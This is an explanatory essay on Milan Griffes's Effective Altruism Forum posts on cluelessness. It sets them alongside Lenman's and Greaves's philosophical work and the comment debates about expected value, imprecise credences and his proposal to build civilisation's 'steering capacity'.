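# Milan Griffes's posts on cluelessness, including "Doing good while clueless"

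## The problem Griffes took up: Lenman and Greaves, 2000 to 2016

Milan Griffes is a former analyst at GiveWell, which ranks charities by how much good they do per dollar. Griffes published four linked posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (EA), the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The posts are "What consequences?" (23 November 2017), "Just take the expected value" (21 December 2017), "How tractable is cluelessness?" (29 December 2017) and "Doing good while clueless" (15 February 2018). In them, Griffes argues that we do not know the overall effect of most attempts to do good, that research will not fully solve this problem, and that we should therefore favour work that helps civilisation steer its future.

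Cluelessness means having no idea which of two actions has the better overall consequences. Griffes took the word from academic philosophy, in particular from Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016). Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, was answering a 2000 article by James Lenman.

### Lenman's argument

Lenman's article, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness", attacks consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences determine whether it is right. Its best-known story, which Derek Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2020), takes place in southern Germany around 100 BC. A bandit called Richard has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie. He finds her hiding in a house and, on a whim, lets her live. Lenman then supposes that Angie was an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so that Richard's mercy led to millions of deaths.

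The Hitler example illustrates a general point. Killing someone, sparing someone or introducing two friends who later have children together all change who is born, and philosophers call such acts identity-affecting. The people who exist because of the act have children, and they also shift the timing of other people's days, which changes which children those people conceive. Shiller estimates that the number of people affected at least doubles, on average, with each generation. If different people would create a different history, then a great many ordinary acts have enormous, unpredictable effects centuries later.

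MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, a handout from a 2009 ethics course, sets out the conclusions Lenman draws. The effects we can foresee are a tiny fraction of an act's actual effects. If the right act is the one with the best actual effects, then for many morally serious acts we can hardly tell whether we are acting rightly. Starting the Holocaust was itself a massively identity-affecting act, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler did wrong in starting it. Lenman argues that we can tell, and that consequentialism is therefore false.

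Lenman uses a case, which Tyler Cowen describes in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006), to counter the likely consequentialist reply that we should go by the effects we can see and leave the rest out. An Allied commander must choose between two French beaches for the D-Day landings. One is probably much better than the other, and the future of civilisation may depend on the choice, but the commander has no military reason to prefer either. Landing at beach A will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks this is at best an extremely weak reason to choose beach B, because the real difference between the beaches, if we knew it, would matter far more. The invisible effects of an ordinary good deed would outweigh its visible benefits in much the same way. Lenman concludes in favour of theories that focus on people's character and the quality of their will, "broadly Kantian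 or Aristotelian in spirit".

The dog example is less damaging than it looks. As the MIT handout points out, a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake, so we have no reason to discount the considerations we know about because there are others we don't. Cowen presses the point with higher visible stakes, supposing that someone is about to set off a nuclear bomb in midtown Manhattan. Stopping the bomber would also change who is born and might lead to another Hitler, but nobody would let the bomb go off for that reason.

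Cowen suspects that the dog example is persuasive because of a different intuition, which he calls the Principle of Roughness. According to this principle, a small improvement to one of two roughly equal options need not make it the better one. For example, someone who ranks Beethoven about as highly as Mozart need not rank Beethoven higher when another of his two-minute bagatelles is discovered. In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Joanna Burch-Brown used a statistical argument to claim that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we know little about most of those consequences.

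### Greaves on the simple cases

Greaves starts by agreeing with much of Lenman's argument. She rejects the suggestion of two earlier consequentialists, G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart, that an act's effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond in Smart's image. Her example is helping an old lady across the road. Stopping to help delays the helper, the old lady and the people they meet by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child goes on to do is then an effect of stopping, and the difference between one whole life and another is very likely to outweigh one safe crossing.

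Shiller has since tried to defend the idea that an act's effects fade over time. If nature contains enough genuine chance, each act leaves open a huge number of futures, and the spread of possible futures may be much the same whichever act is chosen, just as a card's position before a fair shuffle doesn't affect its chance of ending up on top. This defence requires real indeterminism, whereas Greaves assumes determinism for simplicity.

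The long-run effects also won't reliably cancel out. Greaves appeals to random walks. If n independent effects are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the average distance of their total from zero grows in proportion to the square root of n. With a hundred times as many effects, the total is typically about ten times further from zero. Greaves therefore accepts that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will actually turn out better than another.

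That would be a disaster only if decisions could be based on nothing but actual results. The usual alternative is expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, where the probabilities are the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, at the time of choosing. Greaves asks what an unforeseeable effect adds to this sum. Helping the old lady might, through some long chain of events, put an extra murderous dictator into the 22nd century. But *not* helping her might do the same through an exactly parallel and equally plausible chain, so one ought to give the two possibilities equal credence.

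A commenter under *What consequences?* later wrote the condition compactly. For a long-run story C and an act A,

P(C given A) = P(C given not-A).

C adds to the difference in expected value between acting and not acting by its value multiplied by the difference between these two probabilities. The probabilities are equal, so C drops out, and so does every other story of the same kind. The only effect left to count is that the old lady gets safely to the other side. The other effects cancel in expectation, but the actual effects may still be huge.

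Lenman anticipated this reply. It relies on the principle of indifference, under which we should give equal credence to mutually exclusive possibilities when we have no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose you know only that someone is about to take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. The cover is either red or not red, which suggests a credence of 1/2 in red. But it could also be red, blue, green, yellow or some other colour, which suggests 1/5. Many philosophers have concluded that the principle is false, and Lenman agrees.

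Greaves replies that the paradox refutes only the unrestricted principle, and that some restricted version must be true because we need one. If you know nothing about a coin except that it has a head and a tail, any credence in heads other than 1/2 seems arbitrary. Drawing conclusions from a medical trial also requires a starting assumption about how likely the drug was to work, and the standard "flat" assumption is a form of indifference. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), had already argued that nobody can defend the principle independently, and that if it fails, practical rationality as a whole fails too.

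This is a good answer to Lenman, but Greaves admits that nobody yet knows how to state the restricted principle for most of the cases that matter. She relies on our being able to recognise a good application when we see one, and thinks the old lady is clearly such a case. She seems right about the stories of dictators and hurricanes, which are just as plausible if the act is swapped for its opposite.

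### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the cases above simple. In a second kind, complex cluelessness, the symmetry is missing. It arises when we have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one act would tend to be substantially better than those of another, some reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh one set of reasons against the other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets and which charity evaluators consistently ranked near the top when she was writing. The standard calculation counts the deaths of children under five that the nets prevent. In lecture slides on the same argument, she uses a figure of $3,000 for each child saved. If each child lives 60 more years, that comes to about $50 per quality-adjusted life year (a year lived in full health), which is very cheap.

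Saving a child also has systematic effects on other people, which the calculation leaves out. The population is larger by one for about 60 years, and the child will probably have children. Lower child mortality also changes how many children families choose to have, though it is hard to estimate by how much. Even if demographers settled the net effect on population, we would still have to ask whether the world has too many people or too few, and there are serious arguments on both sides. Greaves also cites Emily Clough's worry that foreign-funded health services may weaken the pressure on governments to provide their own. The slides also include the effect of wealth on the risk of human extinction. Greaves thinks these effects together almost certainly amount to more than 60 life years, and that we do not know whether they are good or bad.

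Greaves argues that we can't apply the principle of indifference again here and treat both sides as equally likely. Moving your hand to the left might set off a hurricane in Bangladesh that makes many people homeless, which leads to an uprising and then to democratic reform, but keeping your hand still could do all of that by the same kind of route. The arguments about population lack this symmetry. The argument that the world is underpopulated rests on different facts and values from the argument that it is overpopulated, and no sensible rule requires us to believe a claim to degree 1/2 whenever the case for and against it is inconclusive.

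Greaves adds that complex cluelessness bothers people in a way the dictator stories don't. Some would-be donors hold back because they want more assurance that their money does good. Others give less as a hedge.

### One credence or many

Greaves first considers the response that there is nothing special about being clueless in this second sense. On the orthodox Bayesian view, a rational person has a definite credence in everything relevant, so the donor should settle on some number, work out the expected value and act on it. Greaves calls this the sceptical response and says that it "may in the end be the correct one".

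She then explores the alternative that the evidence in complex cases may be too thin to support any single probability, and that rationality requires imprecise credences. Imprecise credences are represented by a set of probability functions, called the agent's representor, instead of a single function. On this view, when someone is clueless between two acts, some functions in their representor give one act the higher expected value and others give the other act the higher expected value.

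An invented example shows how far apart these views can be. A donation does 1 unit of good now. It also shifts the far future by +1,000 units with probability p, and by −1,000 units otherwise. Its expected value is

1 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1 + 1,000(2p − 1).

If the long-run effects are of the simple kind, indifference sets p at 0.5. The expected value is then 1, the good the donor can see, although the actual result will be either +1,001 or −999. If the effects are complex and p may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the expected value ranges from −199 to +201, so its sign is undetermined. The break-even point is p = 0.4995, so a very small drop below even odds makes the expected value negative. Two donors with the same evidence could follow the orthodox advice and reach opposite conclusions, since settling on 0.52 gives an expected value of +41 and settling on 0.48 gives −39.

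Better evidence about the immediate benefit hardly helps the donor whose credences are imprecise. If the donation turns out to do 2 units of good now, the range becomes −198 to +202. Like the new bagatelle in Cowen's comparison of composers, this is a real improvement but too small to settle the question.

Representors alone do not determine what someone should do, so Greaves considers three decision rules, and later work has proposed others. A liberal rule permits an act unless some alternative does better on every probability function in the set, so the donor in the example may give or not give. The donor would then choose arbitrarily, but people also do that, without unease, when they know two options are equally good, so Greaves doubts that this rule captures what is troubling. A restrictive rule forbids an act if an alternative does better on even one of the functions. This makes both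 giving and not giving wrong, but Greaves sees no reason why such a dilemma should feel like cluelessness. Under the third rule, which she calls supervaluational, it is indeterminate whether either act is permitted. The donor wants to do what morality permits, but there is no settled fact about what that is. Greaves finds this rule the most promising of the three.

Greaves is only weakly committed to the whole model, and she doesn't claim to prove that rational donors must have imprecise credences. She describes the second half of the paper as much more tentative than the first, and she ends with a doubt about her own diagnosis. Her conditions for complex cluelessness also hold when a government decides whether to go to war, and when someone chooses a degree course or wonders whether to give up caffeine. Most people live with the arbitrariness of such choices without much distress. Greaves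 suggests that either donors should learn to do the same, or their discomfort comes from something her conditions have missed.

### Does the distinction hold?

Elaine Lok-Lam Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases collapses, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Yim returns to the example of the old lady, who may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger to encourage them to help others. They may then grow up more charitable and more sympathetic to effective altruism, whose effects are Greaves's own example of the complex kind. Leaving the old lady at the kerb is not equally likely to inspire her grandchildren in this way, so the story has no equally plausible counterpart. Yim expects social science and psychology to uncover more of these tendencies. If so, most acts that affect other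 people will have systematic effects, which will have further systematic effects, and at least one effect in the chain is likely to be complex.

This seems right as an objection to calling the old lady a purely simple case. It does less harm to the distinction between simple and complex if we use it to sort effects instead of acts. Helping her across the road has countless effects because it changes who is later conceived, and we can still set those effects aside by the principle of indifference. Lenman based his case against consequentialism on them, so Greaves's answer to him stands. The same act may also have a few effects with a definite tendency, and these need separate treatment. Yim's conclusion is less surprising than it first appears, because Greaves already says that complex cases are everywhere in ordinary life.

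Greaves also requires the opposed reasons to point to substantial differences, and a complex effect can be too weak to change a verdict. If the donor in the invented example can narrow p to between 0.4998 and 0.5002, the expected value lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the donation is a good one. If the range is even slightly wider, from 0.499 to 0.501, the expected value runs from −1 to +3. So someone who defends helping the old lady across the road has to show that her grandchildren's possible careers in philanthropy matter little compared with her safe crossing. Pointing out that the story is speculative does not show that. Her case may differ from the bednets case only in degree.

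## November and December 2017: why we do not know the net effect of our actions

### Three classes of consequences

Greaves treats EA as the most vivid case of a general philosophical problem. In *Consequentialist Cluelessness*, the sequence that collects the four posts, Griffes focuses mainly on what the problem means for EA, and starts by asking how to decide which consequences of an action to consider.

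*What consequences?* divides the consequences of an action into three classes. Proximate consequences happen soon, to those the agent means to help, and are fairly easy to measure. Indirect consequences also happen soon, but to others, and are harder to measure. Long-run consequences happen much later, to anyone, and Griffes thinks we can at best estimate them. People in EA often used the term "flow-through effects" for both of the last two classes. Griffes avoids it because it doesn't separate near-term effects from long-run ones.

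He then describes two habits of thought in EA. One, which he calls the brute-good approach, is to convert all benefits into a single proximate unit and compare charities by it. GiveWell does this with deaths averted and "deaths-averted equivalents". The other is to judge actions only by their effect on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Griffes quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in "Astronomical Waste" that utilitarians can simplify their goal to "Minimize existential risk!"

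People in EA pay attention to the immediate effects or to the very distant future, and mention the effects in between only in passing or not at all. Griffes thinks these neglected effects probably make up a substantial part of most interventions' impact, though he doesn't estimate how much.

Griffes notes in a footnote that leaving out the other effects would be harmless if they were negligible, if they cancelled out, or if on balance they pointed the same way as the proximate effects. He mainly argues against cancelling out, citing Greaves on why the symmetry it relies on fails in complex cases. But a defender of bednets would more likely say that the other effects point the same way. Griffes quotes Owen Cotton-Barratt, who argued in 2014 that helping people now also tends to have good long-term effects, so the short-term impact is a reasonable proxy. Griffes has no general argument against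 this view, only examples in which it might fail.

### Bednets and aerosols

His main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which Greaves also used. In 2017 the charity funded its largest distribution up to then, over 12 million nets in Uganda. This was probably a very cheap way to save lives, counting only the effect on malaria. But Uganda had a long history of conflict with armed groups, including the Lord's Resistance Army in the north and Al-Shabab in the capital, and Griffes thought there was still some risk of civil war or a coup.

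He suggests several ways the nets might do harm. Some of the children they save might become child soldiers, which would make the region less stable. Importing millions of nets might disrupt local suppliers and make Ugandans resent foreign aid. Saving children during a fundamentalist Christian revival might also make the revival's values more likely to become permanently entrenched.

Griffes claims that each effect has an unknown but non-negligible probability, not necessarily a high one. Because there are many such possibilities, he argues, we are clueless about the overall impact.

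The conclusion depends heavily on what "non-negligible" means. As an invented example, suppose the nets save 10,000 children and a civil war would kill a million people. If the nets raise the chance of war by 1 in 10,000, they cause 100 deaths in expectation and are still clearly worthwhile. If they raise it by 1 in 100, they cause 10,000 deaths in expectation, as many as they prevent. Griffes gives no reason to think the true figure is close to 1 in 100.

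All his stories also give reasons to expect harm, whereas Greaves requires reasons on both sides. Her version of the bednet case is more convincing because it has arguments about population size on both sides.

Griffes gives a smaller example from animal welfare. In 2013 activists staged a "die-in" at a Chipotle restaurant in San Francisco and confronted customers about the treatment of farm animals. The protest probably raised awareness among the people there, but it may also have divided the movement or made it look dangerous.

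Griffes thinks cluelessness is a milder problem for work on existential risk, because the people who do it can compare projects by one clear criterion, how much each reduces the risk. But they still need a believable estimate of that reduction, and he uses stratospheric aerosol injection to show how hard it is to get one.

The idea is to put sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, where they would reflect sunlight and cool the planet. It might cost only tens of billions of dollars, so a small country suffering badly from climate change could try it without anyone else's consent. If it went wrong, it might cool the planet so much that nobody could live on the surface.

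Suppose someone is deciding whether to draw public attention to the technology. Publicity might lead to international agreements on its use, which would probably reduce existential risk. It might also prompt some governments that hadn't considered the technology to start their own programmes, which would probably increase the risk. Working in secret isn't clearly safer, because secrets leak, and leaked knowledge might do more harm than if it had been published.

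This is a better example than the bednets, because it has plausible reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. It also makes the advantage of a clear criterion look smaller, because knowing we want to reduce existential risk doesn't help much when we can't tell whether a project reduces or increases it. But Griffes thinks a more detailed study of the strategic situation would make the estimates more believable.

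### Objections to the first post

Griffes's most criticised example is an Austrian physician in the 1890s who attends a sick infant, Adolf Hitler. The immediate effects favour treating him, but in the long run it might have been better to let him die, though Griffes allows that Nazism might have arisen without Hitler. Griffes answers the objection that the physician couldn't have known this by saying that it only shows how serious the problem is, since the physician is clueless about which action would be best.

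A commenter objected that the example undermines Griffes's point. The baby might instead have become a great scientist, and the physician has no reason to think either outcome more likely. The two possibilities therefore cancel out in expectation, so the example shows only simple cluelessness.

The commenter is right about Hitler. Griffes's literal cluelessness concerns actual results, and Greaves accepts that we are clueless about those but thinks this harmless to anyone who goes by expected value. But the case may also involve complex cluelessness, because saving any child affects the size of the population, which is Greaves's own example of a complex effect. If the physician has a problem, it comes from this effect and would arise with any other baby.

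Griffes replied that he found the distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fuzzy, and noted that Greaves herself admits her talk of "systematic tendencies" is imprecise. He suggested that cluelessness might be simple when every consequence we imagine has an opposite that feels about as likely, but he found this too subjective because it depends on what we happen to imagine. Another commenter answered with the equal-probability condition described earlier, which compares the same consequence with and without the act. This is an improvement because we no longer have to think up an opposite, though we still have to judge whether the consequence is equally likely either way.

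Someone else said that killing a random baby in case it becomes a dictator obviously does more harm than good, and that one could do the maths. Griffes shared the intuition but thought the maths would be hard, because it would need believable figures for the long-run harm from a totalitarian dictatorship and the harm from making infanticide socially acceptable.

The commenter who had called the Hitler case simple also complained about the terminology, saying that there was already an academic literature on cluelessness and that it wasn't clear whether Griffes disagreed with it or was restating it for a new audience. Griffes answered that Greaves's paper was the most useful academic work he had found and that its arguments against Lenman had convinced him. He kept his own terms because Greaves had no terms that separated near effects from distant ones.

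That is true, but the distinction doesn't help his argument much, because calling an effect "indirect" doesn't tell us whether to worry about it. Greaves sorts effects by the evidence we have about them, while Griffes sorts them by when they happen and to whom. If a charity's work changes which child a couple conceives next week, that indirect effect is near in time, but we have no reason to expect it to be good or bad. Resentment of foreign aid is also indirect and near in time, but its effects may tend in one direction.

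Griffes and a commenter also discussed whether most acts matter much in the long run. The commenter, who mentioned sceptical posts by the economist Robin Hanson, thought that impact on the far future probably follows a power law, so that a few actions matter enormously and most hardly matter. Griffes agreed, but said it was very hard to tell in advance which are which. The commenter wasn't convinced, and suggested looking for pivotal events in history that resemble the proposed action, then estimating how many people had done similar things, to see how often such actions turn out to be pivotal.

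This seems a reasonable way to estimate how large an action's effects will be. It is less helpful for judging whether those effects will be good, since people can agree that an event was pivotal and still disagree about whether it made the world better.

Another reader asked about existing models that compare several kinds of impact numerically. Griffes said he was generally sceptical that we could model far-future outcomes with the information we had, but he hadn't thought carefully about those particular models.

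### The appeal to expected value

A month later, in "Just take the expected value", Griffes considered a possible "rationalist" reply that cluelessness is only a special case of uncertainty about facts, so we can make our best guesses and choose the option with the highest expected value. This is close to the sceptical response that Greaves thinks may be correct.

Griffes accepts the method in the abstract but has two doubts about using it in practice. One is about where the numbers come from. He thinks we can formally assign probabilities only when we have listed every possible outcome, which we can't do for most real decisions. He cites Leonard Savage, who developed much of the theory behind Bayesian statistics and thought Bayesian decision theory applied only in "small worlds". We can still make subjective estimates, but Griffes considers an estimate suspect unless it comes from a clearly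 stated model of the world. People who give a probability often can't explain it beyond saying it seems about right.

Griffes also doubts the way we get from several estimates to one. When more than one probability seems sensible, he says, people settle on a best guess without knowing how they chose it. He adds that this would be a problem even if every estimate came from a clear model.

The demand for a complete list of outcomes is too strong. We can always complete a list by adding "something else" and giving it a probability. But it is hard to say how good or bad "something else" would be, and Griffes's doubt is more convincing on this point.

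### His reading of Greaves

Griffes quotes the passage in which Greaves introduces imprecise credences, then explains it. He says that real-world agents don't assign precise probabilities. Instead, they consider several probabilities for each outcome, and these "sum to" the agent's representor.

This changes her claim, which is about what rationality requires and not about how people actually think.

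A representor is also a set of probability functions, so probabilities don't sum to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member is a single probability function. If we ask the whole committee about one outcome, we get several probabilities for it. Looking at the answers one question at a time can lose information. Suppose half the members are confident that bednets increase the population and that a larger population is bad. The other half are confident that bednets reduce the population and that a larger population is good. The committee is split on both questions, yet every member thinks that the effect of bednets on population is harmful.

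Griffes changed the claim from one about what is rational to one about what people do, and this hurt his case in the comments. One commenter replied that they didn't hold multiple probabilities in this way, and that people who did were presumably making a mistake. This is a fair answer to a claim about real people, but it doesn't answer Greaves, who suggests that the evidence sometimes requires such a state of mind.

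Griffes's worry that the step to a best guess is opaque also has no counterpart in her model, because an agent with imprecise credences stays neutral and never takes that step. He is criticizing people who do settle on one number, and he could have done so without mentioning imprecise credences.

### Can we average the estimates?

Several commenters thought that Bayesians had already solved the problem of multiple estimates. One said that Griffes was partway to reinventing Bayesian model uncertainty, in which we give each model a probability and average their predictions:

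P(outcome) = the sum, over all models, of P(outcome given the model) × P(model).

Griffes asked for an example. The commenter said they weren't qualified to teach a class in Bayesian statistics, and Griffes found it strange that someone could know the problem was solved without being able to show how.

An example isn't hard to construct. Take the invented donation that does 1 unit of good now and shifts the far future by 1,000 units one way or the other. Suppose an optimistic model puts p, the probability of a good shift, at 0.6 and a pessimistic one puts it at 0.4. If we give the optimistic model a weight of w, then

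p = 0.6w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.2w.

With equal weights, p is 0.5 and the expected value of the donation is 1. So the commenters were right that having several estimates doesn't stop us from calculating an expected value. But the donation is worth making only if w is above 0.4975, so someone who can't say why w should be 0.52 and not 0.48 still can't tell whether to donate. Griffes's complaint about the opaque step now applies to the choice of weights, and a defender of imprecise credences would say the evidence doesn't justify any particular choice.

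### Should credences come from models?

The longest argument began when a commenter said they were surprised by Griffes's conclusion that following expected value isn't a sufficient response to cluelessness. They thought expected value does give a theoretical answer, apart from some problems with infinite values. They acknowledged that people can only approximate it messily, but said that human reasoning is messy in general.

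Jesse Clifton, who had commented on drafts of the post and whom Griffes credits with the point about clear models, replied that approximation wasn't the problem. On the subjective theory there is no true expected value to approximate, only whatever follows from a person's own probabilities and values. Clifton wanted those probabilities to have a basis, such as "models of the world that have a track-record of predictive success". Without one, it is reasonable to ask why they should carry much weight in a decision.

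Another commenter agreed, saying that in their experience expected-value calculations often change a lot when one input changes, and that few people seem aware of this. The commenter also said that in studies of intelligence analysts, key assumptions turned out to be wrong 25% of the time, and that most scenarios have more than four of them. If five independent assumptions each have a 75% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. Someone replied that this shows a weakness in how we build models, not in expected value, which seems correct.

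The main defender of the Bayesian view argued that a credence is a person's estimate, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is believable. People whose estimates aren't robust to information they don't have are vulnerable to the optimizer's curse, but that doesn't make expected value the wrong method. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* introduces the curse with an executive who is sceptical of an analysis recommending an innovative investment, even though the analysis seems fair. The scepticism can be justified, because when we make rough estimates for many options and choose the highest, we will usually choose one that we have overestimated. A Bayesian can correct for this by discounting the rougher estimates more heavily.

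Clifton asked what it could mean for a subjective probability to be "robust", and the commenter gave an example. Someone who knows nothing about Pepsi has a credence of 50% that its stock will beat the market next month. An insider then explains why the company is better than the market thinks, and this person's credence rises to 55%. Someone else has spent a week talking to people at Pepsi and studying information the market doesn't have, and has found as much good news as bad. Their credence is also 50%, but the same explanation raises it only to 51%, or not at all.

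A simple model gives the same numbers. Let a person's credence be the favourable share of all the evidence they have weighed. The newcomer's opinion has the weight of 9 pieces of evidence, 4.5 of them favourable, and the researcher's has the weight of 49, with 24.5 favourable. The insider adds one favourable piece to each:

- newcomer: 5.5/10 = 55%
- researcher: 25.5/50 = 51%

So a Bayesian can distinguish a well-researched 50% from an ignorant one. Both people expect to break even on an even-money bet today, so the example doesn't show that they should bet differently. But the newcomer should be willing to pay more than the researcher to hear from the insider before betting. If the news is equally likely to be good or bad, and they can then bet $100 either way, hearing it is worth $10 to the newcomer and $2 to the researcher.

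Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, later used a similar idea to explain complex cluelessness without giving up precise credences. Lewis thinks many questions about our influence on the deep future are extremely hard but not hopeless to investigate, and that it is a grave mistake to guess at them while working hard on easier questions that matter less. A view in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, published by Griffes's former employer, GiveWell, departs further from orthodox Bayesianism. It gives the shakier of two expected-value estimates less weight in the decision itself, even if that estimate already includes a Bayesian adjustment.

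Clifton objected that the two people in the Pepsi example differed only in the variance of their beliefs about the stock's future value, and that variance doesn't measure how well the evidence supports a belief. He is right about variance in general, since the results of a fair roulette wheel vary widely even though we have excellent evidence about it. But as the commenter pointed out, the two people's credences do rest on different amounts of evidence.

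Clifton's deeper worry was whether the procedure that produced a credence tracks reality. The commenter replied that this made no sense, because it amounted to worrying that one's credences have nothing to do with one's credence. Clifton answered that people do care about calibration training and about Brier scores, which measure how close forecasts come to what happens. Clifton added that it isn't obviously nonsense to ask, "P is my credence, but should I trust it?"

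Clifton seems right about this. If the things I call 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, I have good reason to distrust my next 90% estimate. A Bayesian can agree, treating the poor record as evidence and lowering that estimate.

Part of the dispute comes from what each side means by probability. Clifton said that, for a Bayesian, evidence can't support a credence well or badly, except in the sense that someone has updated correctly or incorrectly. That is true if probabilities are only a person's degrees of belief. But Greaves notes that we could instead define expected value with evidential probabilities, which are the ones a person's evidence supports. Someone's credence could then be wrong even if they updated correctly.

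Later writers have looked for other standards. *Whose expected value?* discusses deferring to an ideal agent who reasons over vastly more hypotheses than we do, and Clifton has since suggested imagining the model we would write down with all the time we needed. Both give our credences a standard to match, but we can't check whether they match it.

The demand for a track record is hardest to meet for the long-run effects that Griffes cares about most. Nobody has a record of predicting what bednets will do to a country over several centuries. If that makes a positive estimate of those effects untrustworthy, negative and zero estimates are untrustworthy too. The Bayesian commenter made the related point that giving up subjective estimates won't make us better at telling which estimates are correct, because the long-run results are just as hard to observe. Griffes agreed that the difficulty applies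 to both kinds of estimate.

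## December 2017 to February 2018: limits of foresight and the case for steering capacity

In "How tractable is cluelessness?", posted on 29 December 2017, Griffes argued that further investigation would only partly resolve our uncertainty about whether an action does more good than harm. His last post, on 15 February 2018, was about what to do instead.

### How much research can tell us

Griffes asks how much we need to know before acting, and how much we can find out by thinking and investigating. To answer the first question, he uses Bostrom's term "crucial consideration", which means a fact or argument that would overturn a decision rather than just adjust it. For example, a donor who learns that bednets wear out a year early should lower their estimate of the benefit, but one who learns that the nets make a civil war much more likely may have to stop giving. Griffes suggests that we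 know enough to act when we have found all the crucial considerations that bear on the decision, because overlooking one of these might be disastrous, while overlooking an ordinary consideration by definition isn't.

Griffes thinks we can plausibly do this for the indirect consequences of many interventions, the ones that affect other people soon afterwards, because we find more of them the longer we investigate. Long-run consequences are harder, because the world's complexity makes forecasts worse the further ahead they extend. He doubts that anyone will soon make believable predictions of an intervention's effects more than 30 years out. Most decisions have effects well beyond that, so some crucial considerations may lie past the limit of our foresight, and we have no way to check whether they do.

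Griffes says that because the future is so vast, even a small chance that there is a crucial consideration we haven't discovered should make us hesitate. He concludes that we should follow an ethical precautionary principle and always act as if there were one.

The 30-year figure is his judgement rather than a calculation, and it doesn't apply equally to everything. If humanity died out in 2040, we could safely predict that there would be no people in 2400, so a good forecast for the next few decades can tell us something about the very distant future. It tells us much less about the distant effects of bednets, because how they affect Uganda in 2400 depends on countless things that happen in between.

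It also seems too strict to require every crucial consideration. As an invented example, suppose a project appears to do 1 unit of good, and there are five undiscovered considerations. Each has an independent 10% chance of reversing the sign of the project's effect. Each one multiplies the expected value by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the expected value is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

The project is still worth doing, though it is only a third as good as it looked. With 20 such considerations, the expected value falls to about 0.01. If we can't say whether the chance of a reversal is above or below 50%, we don't know whether the expected value of the original project is positive or negative. The result therefore depends heavily on how many undiscovered considerations there are and how likely each is to reverse the verdict, neither of which Griffes estimates.

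### Does the principle lead to paralysis?

Griffes's precautionary principle can't be used in the usual way, to rule out the risky option, because doing nothing also has long-run consequences, and an undiscovered consideration might count against that too. He makes a similar point when he denies that his principle leads to "analysis paralysis", since the world is already changing and putting all our resources into analysis would itself be a decision. He thinks we should concentrate on some areas and avoid others.

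A commenter wondered whether some paralysis might be good, and suggested that perhaps we should reject any action unless we are very confident about its long-term effects. This would rule out radical changes to government policy, or founding a company that becomes very large, but it might still allow frying an egg, which seemed to the commenter unlikely to have large long-term effects. The commenter admitted that the chance of such effects might really be high, in which case we are always in the position of the physician treating the infant Hitler.

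The commenter then imagined a world of populated islands with no travel between them. Nothing done on one island could affect another, which would limit the damage from any single action. Perhaps we could reduce cluelessness by reducing the number of very consequential decisions.

Frying an egg probably has enormous effects, because it affects who is later born, but these are the simple kind that cancel in expectation. The proposal makes more sense as advice to avoid actions with large effects that lean in a definite but disputed direction. Even so, leaving a government policy alone can matter as much as changing it. And if the world had started out connected, cutting the islands off from each other would be one of the most consequential decisions ever made.

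### The spacecraft and its five attributes

Griffes's own proposal assumes that the far future matters a great deal. He doesn't defend this assumption in *Doing good while clueless*, but refers readers to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis argues for it at length. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has no reason to accept the ranking of causes that follows.

He compares our civilisation to a spacecraft whose occupants are looking for a star system to settle. All the promising systems are very far away, and the travellers have no complete map. They can guess where to go and correct their course on the way. Griffes uses "steering capacity" for whatever they need to make the journey successfully, and divides it into five attributes:

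- intent: a clear idea of what they are looking for
- coordination: the ability to agree on where to go
- wisdom: the ability to recognise a promising system, or a threat, when they come across one
- capability: a ship powerful enough to get there
- predictive power: the ability to see far enough ahead to avoid obstacles

The analogy shows how Griffes hopes to get around the limit on foresight. We can't find the crucial considerations a century away, but the people alive then may be able to, because the problems will be close to them. We can help those people be wiser, more capable and better at working together without knowing what they will face. Griffes therefore ranks actions whose main known effects improve steering capacity above other actions.

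He also recommends a portfolio approach, testing many ideas about how to do good in parallel, as long as each project is reversible. Since we are unsure of the net impact of any action, we should be able to undo the ones we come to see as harmful.

The condition is too strict, because nobody can reverse a project's effect on who is born. Publicity about stratospheric aerosols, Griffes's own example, is also hard to reverse, since governments that have heard of the technology won't forget it. He presumably means that we should be able to stop a project and limit further damage. Even this is in tension with some of his priorities, since a constitution or a treaty, for example, is useful partly because it is hard to undo.

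### Which causes move up and which move down

Griffes recommends five kinds of work, though he says his thinking is preliminary and very probably contains errors. The first is finding out what matters, for instance how to compare human lives with animal lives. He mentions research by the Foundational Research Institute, the Global Priorities Project and the Qualia Research Institute, and work on consciousness by the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker.

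He also wants better governance, so that people can settle on shared goals and waste less effort competing for status. He says this could mean improving existing institutions or trying new ones, such as seasteading (building settlements at sea) and Robin Hanson's "futarchy", in which people vote on goals and betting markets determine the policies.

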